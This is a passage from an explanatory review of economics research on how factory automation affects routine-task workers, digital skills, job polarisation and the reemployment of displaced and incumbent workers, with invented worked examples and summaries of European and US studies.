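# Routine-task workers, digital skills and reemployment as factories automate

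## What are routine tasks and digital skills, and how is reemployment studied?

Factory automation is the use of machines and software to do production work that people used to do. At every stage, from power looms and assembly lines to industrial robots, machines took over some tasks and people kept the rest. Since the early 2000s, labour economists have studied which tasks machines take over and what happens to the workers who did them. A widely held view is that people in repetitive jobs, whose steps a programmer could write down, have more trouble finding new work than people with digital skills. Digital skills are the ability to use computers, software or digitally controlled equipment at work.

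Testing that view requires care in choosing which workers to study. An incumbent worker already has a job at a plant when it adopts a new technology, and may well keep that job. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022) reviewed 127 studies in *Technology and jobs* and note that employees whose old work has disappeared sometimes find other useful tasks in the same firm. They counted more findings of labour-creating effects than of labour-replacing ones, though this count ignores the size of each effect. They still concluded that production and manufacturing workers had lost out. A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because a plant closed or laid off much of its workforce. Reemployment means being in paid work again at a stated time after that loss. Most research on reemployment follows displaced workers, whatever caused the closure or layoffs, and few studies observe whom a newly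 automated factory hires.

### The task model

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, introduced the terms that most of this research uses. They wanted to explain why firms that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, a pattern economists called skill-biased technical change. They started from the fact that computers execute stored instructions, and defined a task as routine if machines can do it by "following explicit programmed rules". Routine tasks include moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line and much office work, such as calculation and record-keeping.

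A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down, even if most adults can do it easily. Some nonroutine tasks are cognitive, such as forming a hypothesis, persuading a customer or managing staff. Autor and colleagues expected computers to make workers more valuable in these tasks, because an engineer or manager can do more with cheap and timely information. They expected computers to do little to replace or help workers in manual nonroutine tasks, such as driving a truck or cleaning a building. They expected machines to replace people on a large scale only in routine tasks, whether manual or cognitive.

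In *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content*, Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019) sorted 3,264 tasks from the international classification of occupations one by one. The table applies their sorting to four jobs in one factory.

| Job | Typical task | Task type | Effect of computers in the task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Fits prefabricated parts together | Routine manual | Machines replace the worker |
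| Machine setter | Sets up and runs a stationary machine | Routine manual | Machines replace the worker |
| Maintenance technician | Repairs machines on the line | Nonroutine manual | Little direct effect |
| Cleaner | Cleans halls and equipment | Nonroutine manual | Little direct effect |

Two of these classifications are open to argument. A setter who adjusts an old press to bring it within tolerance uses judgement, and a technician who works out why a line keeps stopping solves problems as well as doing manual work. Mihaylov and Tijdens allow for such mixtures by putting about 13 per cent of their tasks into more than one category. They also don't classify tasks by verb alone. Sorting farm produce is routine in their scheme because machines do it, while sorting the tools and materials that other mine workers need is nonroutine. A task's surroundings matter too. Autor and colleagues, citing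 Herbert Simon, observe that engineers can often automate a manual task that seems to need a human eye if they control the environment around it. Factories are unusually well suited to this kind of control. A robot that cannot pick a bracket out of a jumbled bin may manage when the brackets arrive in a tray, all facing the same way.

Whether a worker is labelled routine also depends partly on when a researcher assigned the label, because the boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks moves with technology. In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque both counted as nonroutine, but software now does both. Mihaylov and Tijdens, judging by what was feasible in 2019, still classified driving as nonroutine but classified written translation as routine.

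The formal version of the model is short. Output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. R and C sit inside the same bracket because a unit of one replaces a unit of the other exactly. No employer will then pay more for a unit of routine labour than for the computer capital that does the same work, so the routine wage equals the price of computer capital and falls with it. Nonroutine pay goes the other way, since each nonroutine worker now has more routine input to work with. Take β = 0.5 and let computer capital become 10 per cent cheaper: the routine wage drops by 10 per cent and the nonroutine wage rises by about 11 per cent. Workers differ in how good they are at each kind of task, and those near the margin switch to nonroutine work. Machines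 fill the gap they leave, and more.

In this model, every worker always has a job, supplies a fixed amount of labour and moves to whichever task pays best. The model thus predicts that pay for routine tasks will fall and workers will move out of them, but it doesn't cover how long a laid-off assembler searches for a job. If such workers have lasting trouble finding work, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as the time and money it takes to learn a different trade.

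The prediction that computers would spread most in industries with more routine work held up reasonably well. Autor and colleagues measured the routine share of task input in 140 American industries in 1960, before computers were common, and compared it with computer use in 1997. Industries with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 later ranked about 19 points higher in computer use, though the routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. This work led to the broader hypothesis of routine-biased technical change, which is that digital technology lowers demand for routine tasks and raises it for nonroutine ones. Economists have used it mainly to explain job polarisation, in which the employment share of middle-wage jobs falls while the shares of low-wage and high-wage jobs rise.

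### Measuring routine intensity

To test these ideas on real workers, researchers need a numerical measure of the tasks in each job. Autor and colleagues used the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles, for which government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They chose five of its 44 ratings as proxies for different kinds of work. Finger dexterity represented routine manual work, and the ability to work to set limits, tolerances or standards represented routine cognitive work. Coordination of eye, hand and foot represented nonroutine manual work. For nonroutine cognitive work, mathematics represented analytic tasks and the planning of activities represented interactive tasks. Later studies usually merge the analytic and interactive categories into one called "abstract".

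Many studies then compress such scores into a single index of routine intensity:

routine intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here "manual" means nonroutine manual only, and ln is the natural logarithm. In an invented example, an assembler scores 8 for routine input, 2 for manual and 2 for abstract, while a maintenance technician scores 3, 6 and 5. The assembler's index is ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2, or 0.69, and the technician's is ln 3 − ln 6 − ln 5, or −2.30. The assembler's index is 3.0 higher, which means the assembler's job is more routine.

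Neither value means much by itself. Multiplying every score by ten lowers both occupations' values by 2.30 and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the index can rank occupations but cannot identify a point at which a job becomes routine. Researchers have to choose that cutoff themselves. The index can also give very different workers the same value. A payroll clerk with scores of 6, 1 and 3 gets 0.69, the same as the assembler, so the "routine workers" in a study may include people who have never worked in a factory.

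Measures built from other ingredients rank jobs differently, and they sometimes contradict each other. Finger dexterity marks a job as routine in the 2003 measure, but it is one of nine obstacles to automation in Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of automation risk, according to a survey of rival measures by Mihaylov and Tijdens. Another index in the survey, by Marcolin, Miroudot and Squicciarini, is based on how much freedom workers have to plan and order their own tasks. Elementary occupations score as the most routine on this index, although they include cleaners, whose work is classed as nonroutine in the task model. Mihaylov and Tijdens suspect that the index partly reflects low skill. Their own measure is the share of an occupation's listed tasks that are routine, and they report moderate to strong correlations between their scores and those of three earlier studies. The measures broadly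 agree but differ on particular jobs. The German and Swedish layoff studies use their own measures, which is one reason to compare their results with care.

All these scores, except those from surveys of individuals, are assigned to occupations, so everyone with the same job title gets the same score. Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, checked how much variation this hides by asking a sample of American workers about their tasks. Among production workers, 51 per cent spent almost all their time on short, repetitive tasks, while 32 per cent spent less than half. Across the task questions and scales, the correlation between workers' answers and their detailed occupations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. Squaring those figures shows that job titles account for roughly 36 to 62 per cent of the differences between workers. These shares are probably too high, because the calculation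 used 241 occupations to fit the answers of 1,333 people.

Repetitive work is not necessarily routine, as the same survey illustrates. Service workers were slightly more likely than production workers to say that they did repetitive tasks almost all the time (53 per cent). Mopping a floor, for example, is repetitive but not routine, because the condition of the floor and the position of the chairs vary.

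*Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work*, a 2019 analysis of worker surveys from 47 countries, found that the content of the same occupation also varies substantially between countries. Work in high-skill occupations is less routine in richer countries, but middle- and low-skill occupations show no such pattern. American ratings may therefore misdescribe the work of a machine operator in Poland or Sweden. Job content can also change while the title stays the same. *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, points out that researchers know much more about the decline of routine occupations than about whether work itself has become less routine.

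Researchers studying job loss may therefore mislabel some workers, putting people who did varied work in the "routine" group and people who did not in the "nonroutine" group. If these errors are more or less random, the difference between the groups will usually look smaller than it is. The bias is harder to predict if employers gave the varied work to their most capable assemblers.

### Digital skills

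Both routine and nonroutine tasks can involve computers, so a routine worker may also have digital skills. Mihaylov and Tijdens classify entering data into a database as a routine cognitive task. They put running a metal-processing plant from computer terminals in a central control room in the same category, but classify operating a single machine directly as routine manual. Using advanced software is nonroutine analytic in their scheme.

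The term "digital skills" covers abilities that take very different amounts of learning. Basic computer use includes email, filling in electronic forms and reading work orders on a screen. Operating digital equipment includes running a computer-controlled lathe, or starting and stopping a robot and responding to its error messages. Programming means writing or changing the instructions that the equipment follows. A person can run a robot cell for years without changing its code, and many office workers who are comfortable with spreadsheets would not know how to run a lathe. Hötte and colleagues list programming, the maintenance of hardware and software, and data management as the new tasks that workplace computers create. Basic computer use is not on that list, so a study that measures it alone misses the skills most directly tied to new digital work.

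Both routine and nonroutine jobs can therefore require many digital skills or few. A fitter who repairs conveyor belts with hand tools does nonroutine work and may have few digital skills. A control-room operator uses digital equipment all day but does work that Mihaylov and Tijdens class as routine. The 47-country analysis also separates the two, treating computer use as one possible influence on how routine a worker's job is, alongside the supply of skills and a country's place in the world economy.

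If displaced control-room operators find work faster than displaced assemblers, the reason might be their digital skills, their better schooling or the cognitive work they did. A fairer test of whether digital skills protect people after a job loss would compare routine workers who have these skills with routine workers who lack them. That requires measuring routine work and digital skills separately.

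### Why researchers study plant closures

People lose or leave jobs for reasons that also affect their chances of getting the next one. A manager who dismisses one assembler out of fifty has probably chosen a weaker worker, while an assembler who resigns may already have a better offer. If researchers compared these people with assemblers who kept their jobs, they would measure the effects of those reasons along with the effects of the departure.

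A plant closure removes most of this problem because everyone loses their job, regardless of performance. Mass layoffs remove slightly less of it, since management may choose whom to keep, but they affect so many people at once that individual performance matters less than in a single dismissal. Workers with good prospects elsewhere may hear rumours of a closure and leave before it happens, so researchers often define the group as everyone who worked at the plant a year or more before it shut.

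They then need an estimate of what would have happened without the closure. For this they find workers of similar age, pay and occupation at plants that stayed open, here called stayers, and compare how the two groups' earnings changed. The method is difference-in-differences:

loss = (change among stayers) − (change among displaced workers)

Here is an invented example. Average earnings before the closure equal 100 in every group, and people without a job count as earning zero.

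| Invented example | Before | After | Change | Loss from displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced routine workers | 100 | 55 | −45 | 0 − (−45) = 45 |
| Their stayers | 100 | 100 | 0 | |
| Displaced nonroutine workers | 100 | 75 | −25 | 2 − (−25) = 27 |
| Their stayers | 100 | 102 | +2 | |

Routine workers lose 45 and nonroutine workers lose 27, so the routine penalty, which is the extra loss of the routine workers, is 18. Comparing only the displaced workers' earnings, 55 and 75, gives a gap of 20. But 2 points of that gap would have appeared even if neither plant had closed, because nonroutine earnings were already rising.

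A group's earnings can fall because some people find no work or because their new jobs pay less. If total earnings drop to 55 per cent of their former level, 55 of every 100 people could be back at full pay while 45 have no job, or all 100 could be working at 55 per cent of their former pay. Reemployment is the problem in the first case and wages in the second, and the remedies differ, so studies that separate employment from wages are much more useful here than studies of earnings alone. The date of measurement also matters, since a group that seems unable to find work after six months may be largely back at work after three years.

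The calculation assumes that, without the closure, the displaced workers' earnings would have moved in step with those of the stayers. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers check whether the two groups' earnings moved together in the years before the closure. Even if they did, when the closure of a town's largest employer lowers pay at nearby firms, stayers in that town lose earnings too, and the estimated loss is too small.

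Attributing the routine penalty to workers' tasks requires a further assumption, because routine and nonroutine workers differ in more than their tasks. They may have different schooling, live in different regions or come from industries with different prospects. Any of these differences could explain part of the 18 points in the example, so researchers try to compare routine and nonroutine workers who are otherwise alike.

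Even a perfect estimate from a plant-closure study would cover only part of the question about automation. These studies normally include plants that closed because demand collapsed, production moved abroad or the owner ran out of money. They measure how losing a job affects a routine worker in an economy where other employers may be automating. They leave out assemblers whose own factory installs robots and stays open. The employer who eventually hires a displaced worker could as easily be a warehouse or a care home as an automated plant.

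## Have routine, middle-wage jobs declined because of automation?

A displaced assembler will take longer to find a similar job if other employers are automating too, because such jobs are becoming scarcer. Economists have tried to measure how far routine jobs have declined across whole economies and how much of the decline automation caused. They rely mostly on counts of jobs in each occupation, which give little information about what happened to the people who held them.

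### How a loss of routine work can shrink the middle

Routine-biased technical change leads to job polarisation only if routine jobs pay middle wages. Many did in the 1990s, when machine operators, assemblers and office clerks typically earned more than cleaners and less than engineers. The table shows an invented economy of 100 jobs that loses ten routine jobs and gains ten nonroutine ones.

| Invented economy of 100 jobs | Low-wage | Middle-wage | High-wage |
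|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| After, if the lost routine jobs paid middling wages | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| After, if the lost routine jobs paid low wages | 20 | 44 | 36 |

Losing the same number of routine jobs leads to polarisation if those jobs paid middling wages, but shifts employment towards better-paid work if they paid low wages. Researchers call the second pattern upgrading.

*Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2011) tracks hours worked in 21 groups of occupations across 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2006. Managers, professionals and technicians gained employment share, as did some low-paid groups, including care workers and cleaners. Clerks, craft workers, machine operators and assemblers lost share. *Digital technologies, new work and policy* (Goos, 2021) charts the three economists' earlier figures by country. The middle-wage share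 fell in all 16 countries, by an average of 8 percentage points. It fell by 1 point in Portugal, 12 in France and 14 in Austria.

The changes in high-wage and low-wage jobs were less uniform. High-wage jobs gained share in 13 countries and low-wage jobs in 11. The low-wage share did not grow in the other five, so these countries don't fit the strict definition of polarisation, although low-wage jobs did better than middle-wage jobs in every country. The evidence that middle-wage jobs lost share is therefore stronger than the evidence that low-wage jobs gained it.

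### Did technology cause the decline?

To look for a cause, Goos and colleagues gave each occupation a routine score, using the database that replaced the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles. They compared occupations within the same industry, country and year. Employment grew about 1.5 per cent a year more slowly in occupations that were one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) more routine. Over 13 years, that gap leaves an occupation about 18 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

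The pattern has lasted. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, extended the period to 2010 and again found polarisation across the 16 countries. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, applied the same method to 15 countries from 2003 to 2018. They estimated that a job one standard deviation more routine than average grew 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly.

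None of these calculations measures machines directly. They combine a fixed routine score with the passage of time, on the assumption that technology advanced faster in more routine occupations. Anything else that steadily reduced employment in the same occupations would produce the same result. In *Work in the Digital Era*, a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues (2025) object that many studies infer or assume that technology is responsible.

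In the task model of Autor and colleagues, pay for routine work falls as computers get cheaper, but Goos and colleagues found no clear link in Europe between an occupation's routine score and its wage growth. They suggest that minimum wages and collective bargaining kept pay from adjusting, especially in middle- and lower-paid jobs. If so, European employers responded to cheaper machines mainly by employing fewer routine workers, which is worse for someone looking for a routine job than a modest pay cut.

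Cheaper machines can also create work. Goos and colleagues give the example of a hamburger made from one bun and one patty. If making patties takes half as many workers, hamburgers become cheaper and people buy more of them. Employment rises among bun-makers and falls by less than half among patty-makers. In the European data, these changes in demand reduced polarisation but did not eliminate it.

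### Tasks lost to machines and new tasks for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), combine these losses and gains in one theory. Making a product requires many tasks, and machines do some while people do the rest. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so the firm may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming a robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because it brings labour back into production.

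Total demand for labour can rise or fall, depending on the sizes of the three effects. A machine that is slightly cheaper than a worker can reduce it more than one that is much cheaper. Suppose an hour of welding by a person costs €30. A robot that does the same work for €28 displaces as many welders as one that does it for €5, but it saves the firm €2 instead of €25. The small saving does little to lower prices or raise sales, so it creates little work elsewhere. New tasks, such as programming the robot, may not help the displaced welders either if employers give that work to people with different training.

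In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the net effect of industrial robots on 722 US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They had no count of robots for each zone, so they calculated its exposure from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. A zone with many car workers counted as highly exposed because car makers installed many robots. A booming American industry might buy robots and hire people at the same time, so they measured the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries.

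They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. These national figures account for benefits that spread between areas through cheaper goods. Directly comparing zones more and less exposed to robots gave losses nearly twice as large. The more exposed zones had not followed a different trend before 1990, which supports the view that robots caused the losses.

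American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the implied national loss is about two jobs for every thousand people. That loss was concentrated in manufacturing areas and is far too small to explain a large decline in middle-wage work. Clerical jobs also declined, which robots cannot explain. If automation caused most of the decline, computers, software and simpler machinery must have contributed much more than robots.

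European estimates are more favourable. Fernández-Macías and colleagues report slightly better employment growth between 1995 and 2017 in industries that used more robots. But growing industries can more easily afford robots, so this association could appear even if each robot replaced people. A regional comparison, closer to the American design, gave a small negative effect for 1995–2005 and a mostly positive one for 2005–2015. The results change with the method, and Fernández-Macías and colleagues do not treat them as proof that robots create jobs. They also note that robots have spread unevenly. In 2016, German car manufacturing had 27 per cent of Europe's robots but less than 1 per cent of EU employment.

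### Which firms account for the decline?

Evidence from individual firms can link the decline more closely to technology. In *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Arntz, Genz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,032 German manufacturing and service establishments about their equipment and matched the answers to employees' social security records. Between 2011 and 2016, the share of employment in routine jobs fell by 2.4 percentage points, while the share in nonroutine cognitive jobs rose by 1.8 points and the share in nonroutine manual jobs by 0.6.

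The routine share fell most among firms that invested mainly in what Arntz and colleagues call frontier technologies, such as artificial intelligence, cloud computing and production systems that control themselves. The typical firm in this group saw its routine share rise slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. The group's overall share fell because large adopters reduced their routine shares and because adopters that had few routine jobs to begin with grew faster than the others.

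An invented example shows how growth alone can lower the share of jobs that are routine. Firm A has 100 workers, 60 of them in routine jobs. Firm B also has 100, but only 20 are in routine jobs. The combined routine share is 40 per cent. Firm B then doubles its workforce, keeping the same mix of jobs, while Firm A stays the same. The combined share falls to 33 per cent, although neither firm has dismissed anyone and the number of routine jobs has risen from 80 to 100.

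The German results rest on only about 170 frontier adopters, and they are associations, which do not prove that the new equipment caused the changes. Arntz and colleagues also had to leave out establishments that closed between 2011 and 2016, so the calculation omits routine jobs lost in plant closures, the losses that matter most for research on displaced workers.

### The case against polarisation

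Critics dispute both the pattern and the explanation. Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017), in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, argue that economists have defined and measured routine work poorly. Using their own task measures, they did not find routine work concentrated in the middle of the skill range. Higher-paid occupations, which tended to be less routine and more cognitive, expanded in most of Europe. On this evidence, routine-biased technical change favours better-paid jobs, much as the older idea of skill-biased change does. Some countries did see polarisation between 1995 and 2007, but they found that routine tasks did not account for it and concluded that technology was not the main cause.

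Rabensteiner and Guschanski, using American occupational ratings, did find the most routine jobs in the middle of the European wage distribution. The disagreement is partly about measurement. For example, cleaners fall into different categories under rival indices, and moving such a large, low-paid group can change where routine work appears in the wage distribution. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, adds in its policy brief *Challenging digital myths* that research on shifts between occupations neglects changes within them, which it considers the larger part of labour market change.

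Fernández-Macías and colleagues argue that upgrading, not polarisation, has been the most common pattern. A study they draw on, covering eight EU countries from 1997 to 2019, found long-run upgrading in Germany, Ireland, Sweden and the group as a whole. Only France polarised consistently. A separate study of 17 large economies found polarisation in only two, the United States and South Korea. Fernández-Macías and colleagues attribute upgrading largely to the growth of services. Public services added mostly good jobs, while private services often grew at both ends of the pay scale. They link the few cases of polarisation more to labour market deregulation than to technology.

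The choice of industries also affects the result. Goos and colleagues left out agriculture, fishing, public administration and education because the data were unsuitable. According to an analysis on VoxEU, an economics website, leaving out agriculture hides part of the decline in low-paid work. Leaving out parts of the public sector could also hide growth in well-paid work. Goos and colleagues report that the exclusions do not explain their findings, but the pattern was different in the VoxEU analysis, which covers the whole workforce in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The best-paid fifth of occupations grew from 20 per cent of employment in the early 1990s to about 30 per cent in 2015, while the share of the lowest-paid occupations fell in every country except the United Kingdom.

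Even the British result depends on how researchers rank jobs. Ranking by earnings gives polarisation, while ranking by education or prestige gives upgrading.

This is a strong case against treating polarisation as universal, but it casts much less doubt on the decline of factory and clerical work. Production workers and office clerks lost ground in all four of those countries, and Fernández-Macías and colleagues describe a shift away from routine occupations. The dispute is mainly about low-paid jobs and causes. Upgrading also need not help displaced routine workers. Fernández-Macías and colleagues point out that it can occur when low-paid jobs disappear faster than well-paid jobs appear, leaving many people unemployed or outside the labour force.

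### What the Great Recession adds

If automation drives the decline in routine jobs, the decline should slow when firms stop buying equipment. Rabensteiner and Guschanski tested this by comparing industries hit hard by the 2007–2009 recession with those hit lightly. Within the hard-hit industries, routine jobs did better relative to other jobs after the recession. In their preferred estimate, moving from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of recession severity raised the annual growth of routine employment by about 2 percentage points.

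The size of the effect is uncertain. Simple comparisons gave 0.7 to 1.5 points, while estimates that used the slump in the same American industries to filter out local causes gave 1.8 to 2.8. The recession still hurt routine workers, since total employment fell in several hard-hit industries. Investment also fell more in these industries, and Rabensteiner and Guschanski conclude that weak demand and uncertainty slowed the adoption of technology.

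The opposite happened in the United States. Studies that Rabensteiner and Guschanski review found that routine job losses there were concentrated around recessions and that employers in hard-hit areas moved towards less routine skills. The two researchers suggest that employment law explains much of the difference from Europe. Within Europe, too, routine jobs fared worse after the recession in countries with lightly regulated labour markets, such as Denmark, than in strictly regulated ones, such as Portugal.

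This explanation leaves some doubt about the role of technology. Where dismissals are expensive, a firm may keep its routine workers through a slump whether or not it had planned to buy machines. The fall in investment supports the technological explanation, but it is hard to separate the effects of technology and dismissal costs with data on whole industries. Either way, the same technology can remove jobs at different speeds in different countries, so American findings may not apply to European workers.

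### Trade and offshoring

Offshoring, the transfer of production abroad, threatens some of the same jobs as automation. To measure each occupation's exposure to offshoring, Goos and colleagues counted how often it appeared in 415 news summaries of European firms' offshoring plans. Machine operators scored high on both offshoring and routine work. Drivers and construction workers scored high on routine work in their index but low on offshoring, because employers cannot easily move a delivery round or a building site abroad. These differences allow a statistical comparison of offshoring and automation.

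Goos and colleagues found that the link between routine work and slow employment growth hardly changed when they accounted for offshoring. Offshoring itself had a smaller effect, and the estimate of that effect shrank when they also included routine scores. For 2003–2018, Rabensteiner and Guschanski found that how easily employers could offshore an occupation's tasks had no statistically significant effect.

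These measures cover firms that move their own work abroad, but are less suited to factories that lose customers to foreign competitors. To study that kind of competition, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, compared US local labour markets between 1980 and 2007. Areas whose industries faced growing Chinese imports lost employment, especially in manufacturing and among people without college degrees. In areas with many routine jobs, employment polarised but did not fall overall.

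Technology thus seems to explain the changing mix of occupations better than trade does, while import competition explains more of the job losses in particular manufacturing towns. Robots are a partial exception, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots also reduced local employment. Trade is unlikely to account for their result, because a zone's exposure to robots was only weakly related to its exposure to imports from China and Mexico. In a single plant, the two causes may be impossible to separate, as when a manufacturer automates because cheaper imports have forced it to lower its prices.

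### Why job counts do not show what happened to workers

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job. If working lives last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5 per cent of an occupation retires each year. Stationary plant and machine operators are the most routine group in Rabensteiner and Guschanski's index, scoring 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The researchers' estimates imply that employment in this group grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in an average occupation. If average employment was flat, employers could have made the whole reduction by not replacing most of the workers who retired.

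The same 2 per cent decline would occur if one plant in fifty closed each year and dismissed everyone, while the others replaced every worker who retired. National statistics on occupations would look the same as if the jobs had disappeared through retirement, with operators finishing their careers where they are. When plants close, however, a few operators lose their jobs all at once, often in the same town.

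Studies of movements into and out of work can separate these possibilities. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2020), in *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, followed individual Americans between survey interviews and found that routine employment declined mainly because people without jobs became less likely to enter routine work. German evidence on robots also points to reduced hiring more than to dismissals.

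Reduced hiring protects workers who already have routine jobs, but it makes reemployment harder for those who have lost theirs. An operator whose plant closes has to compete for the few openings at other employers, even if those employers have never dismissed anyone.

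## What happens to routine workers when their own factory automates?

If routine employment shrinks mainly because employers hire fewer people, workers who already have routine jobs should be fairly safe when their own plant buys new equipment. Economists have tested this by following existing workers for several years after a change in technology and comparing them with similar workers elsewhere. This requires payroll or social security records that track each person across employers.

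### Do incumbent workers keep working?

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2023), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, followed people who worked at West German firms between 1993 and 2010. They measured change with a survey that asked firms every three years whether they had delegated decisions, introduced teamwork, set up profit centres (units that calculate their own costs and results) or restructured departments. A firm's score is its number of yes answers, from zero to four. Firms that scored three or four invested more than twice as much in information technology per employee as firms that scored zero, so the score partly reflects new technology. But it does not count machines, so a firm could score zero after installing a robot or score one after only merging two sales offices.

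Firms that reorganised cut routine work. Compared with firms of similar size in the same industry and region, each additional change lowered the share of routine jobs by 0.23 percentage points over three years, against an average decline of 1.2 points. But people who had held routine jobs before the change were about as likely to be in work three years later as routine workers at other firms. The estimated difference was 0.03 percentage points per change, indistinguishable from zero, and the difference in earnings was also negligible. Given the narrow margin of error, an average employment loss of much more than 1 point is unlikely, even at a firm that made all four changes.

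Genz and Schnabel (2021), in *Digging into the Digital Divide*, used a more direct measure of technology and more recent data. They started with 1,024 establishments from the same German survey that Arntz and colleagues used. None had frontier technology (classed as "4.0" in the survey) in 2011, but 271 had bought some by 2016. Genz and Schnabel matched each worker at an investing establishment with workers at non-investing ones who had the same sex, education level and type of task, and a similar work history.

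Over the five years, workers at the investing establishments spent 25 fewer days with their original employer than the comparison group, or about 1.4 per cent of the period. They spent 22 more days with other employers. They also had two more days of unemployment and one more day outside the labour force, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, so some workers may have left for a better job. Employment in Germany was rising at the time, which made it easier to find another employer.

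Industrial robots had similar effects on German incumbents. In *Adjusting to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen, Südekum and Wößner studied manufacturing workers between 1994 and 2014, measuring exposure by the spread of robots in each industry. According to Genz and Schnabel's summary, robots did not cause more workers to lose their jobs, but more of them changed occupation within the same firm. Incumbents' earnings rose, while new entrants to the labour market did worse. This is what one would expect if firms adjust by hiring fewer people.

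Dutch workers fared worse. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) measured what private firms outside finance spent on automation, over a period that a 2020 draft gives as 2000 to 2016. Firms tend to automate in bursts, with one year of very high spending among many ordinary ones. Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that had such a burst with workers at firms whose burst came later. Automation made existing workers more likely to leave their employer, and over five years the average worker lost income equal to 9 per cent of one year's earnings.

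That is about 33 days' pay, and the loss came mainly from days without work. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study, reports that benefits replaced only part of the lost income. It also reports that wage rates hardly changed, so for most incumbents the danger of automation was losing their job.

### Moving to other work in the same firm

Routine workers whose tasks are no longer needed can move to other jobs in the same firm. Battisti and colleagues found that each additional organisational change raised a routine worker's chance of holding an abstract job three years later by 0.15 percentage points. On average, 2.9 per cent of routine workers made such a move, typically from warehouse worker to technician. About three quarters of the extra moves due to organisational change were within the same firm.

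For every thousand routine workers, one additional change moved only about two out of routine work within three years, including one or two who moved into abstract work. Battisti and colleagues describe this as 69 per cent of the affected routine workers moving up, but the estimate of two is too imprecise to rule out zero, so the 69 per cent is uncertain as well.

After six years, the results were less favourable. By then, an additional change had moved about five in every thousand routine workers out of routine work. Roughly a third of them were in abstract jobs, a third were in nonroutine manual jobs and a third had no recorded job, though the last estimate could be due to chance. Most of the extra moves into abstract work were now to other firms. Moving into manual work did not necessarily mean a pay cut, because manual and routine jobs paid about the same on average.

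Pay grew by 3.7 per cent for workers who moved from routine to abstract jobs, compared with 2.3 per cent for those who stayed in routine work, although abstract jobs paid about a third more than routine jobs on average. A warehouse worker who becomes a technician, for example, probably starts near the bottom of the technicians' pay scale.

Employers that reorganised also trained more of their staff. Each additional change raised the share of employees who received further training by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 18 per cent. The increase was 3.0 points among university graduates, 2.5 among workers with an apprenticeship and 0.8 among those with neither. Workers with the least schooling also started from the lowest rate, about 8 per cent compared with 23 per cent for graduates. Machine operators without a vocational qualification were therefore the least likely to receive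 training, although they probably needed it most.

These training figures describe whole firms, so they do not show that the workers who were trained were the ones who moved into abstract jobs. Comparing firms with different experience of training gives better evidence. Germany has a large apprenticeship system, and firms need qualified trainers to take part, so the share of apprentices in a firm's workforce is a guide to that experience. At firms with no apprentices, organisational change had no effect on moves into abstract work. Where apprentices made up about 3 per cent of the workforce, the middle of the range, each change raised a routine worker's chance of moving into abstract work by about 0.1 percentage points. Where they made up 11 per cent, the increase was about half a percentage point.

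The pattern suggests that firms used to teaching 17-year-olds find it easier to teach 40-year-olds. But firms with many apprentices may also have more skilled jobs to fill or managers who prefer to promote from within, and either could explain the pattern. Still, training by employers has an advantage over public training for unemployed people, because the employer knows which job the training is for and can offer the trainee that job.

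Large manufacturers have announced more retraining than these averages would suggest. Battisti and colleagues cite an agreement between Volkswagen and its union to retrain workers at the Zwickau plant as it automated on a large scale and switched from petrol to electric cars. Bosch, the car parts supplier, planned to spend about €2 billion on retraining. Both companies could expect to keep making cars or parts in large numbers, whereas a firm that automates to survive with half its staff has fewer jobs to retrain people for.

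### Which workers lose

In West Germany, older workers had the clearest losses. For routine workers aged 55 to 59, Battisti and colleagues found that each organisational change lowered the chance of being in work three years later by 1.3 percentage points. Only 42 per cent of this group were still working by then. Most of those who left work did so permanently, and many probably took early retirement. Routine workers aged 50 to 54 had no clear employment loss and still moved into abstract jobs within their firms.

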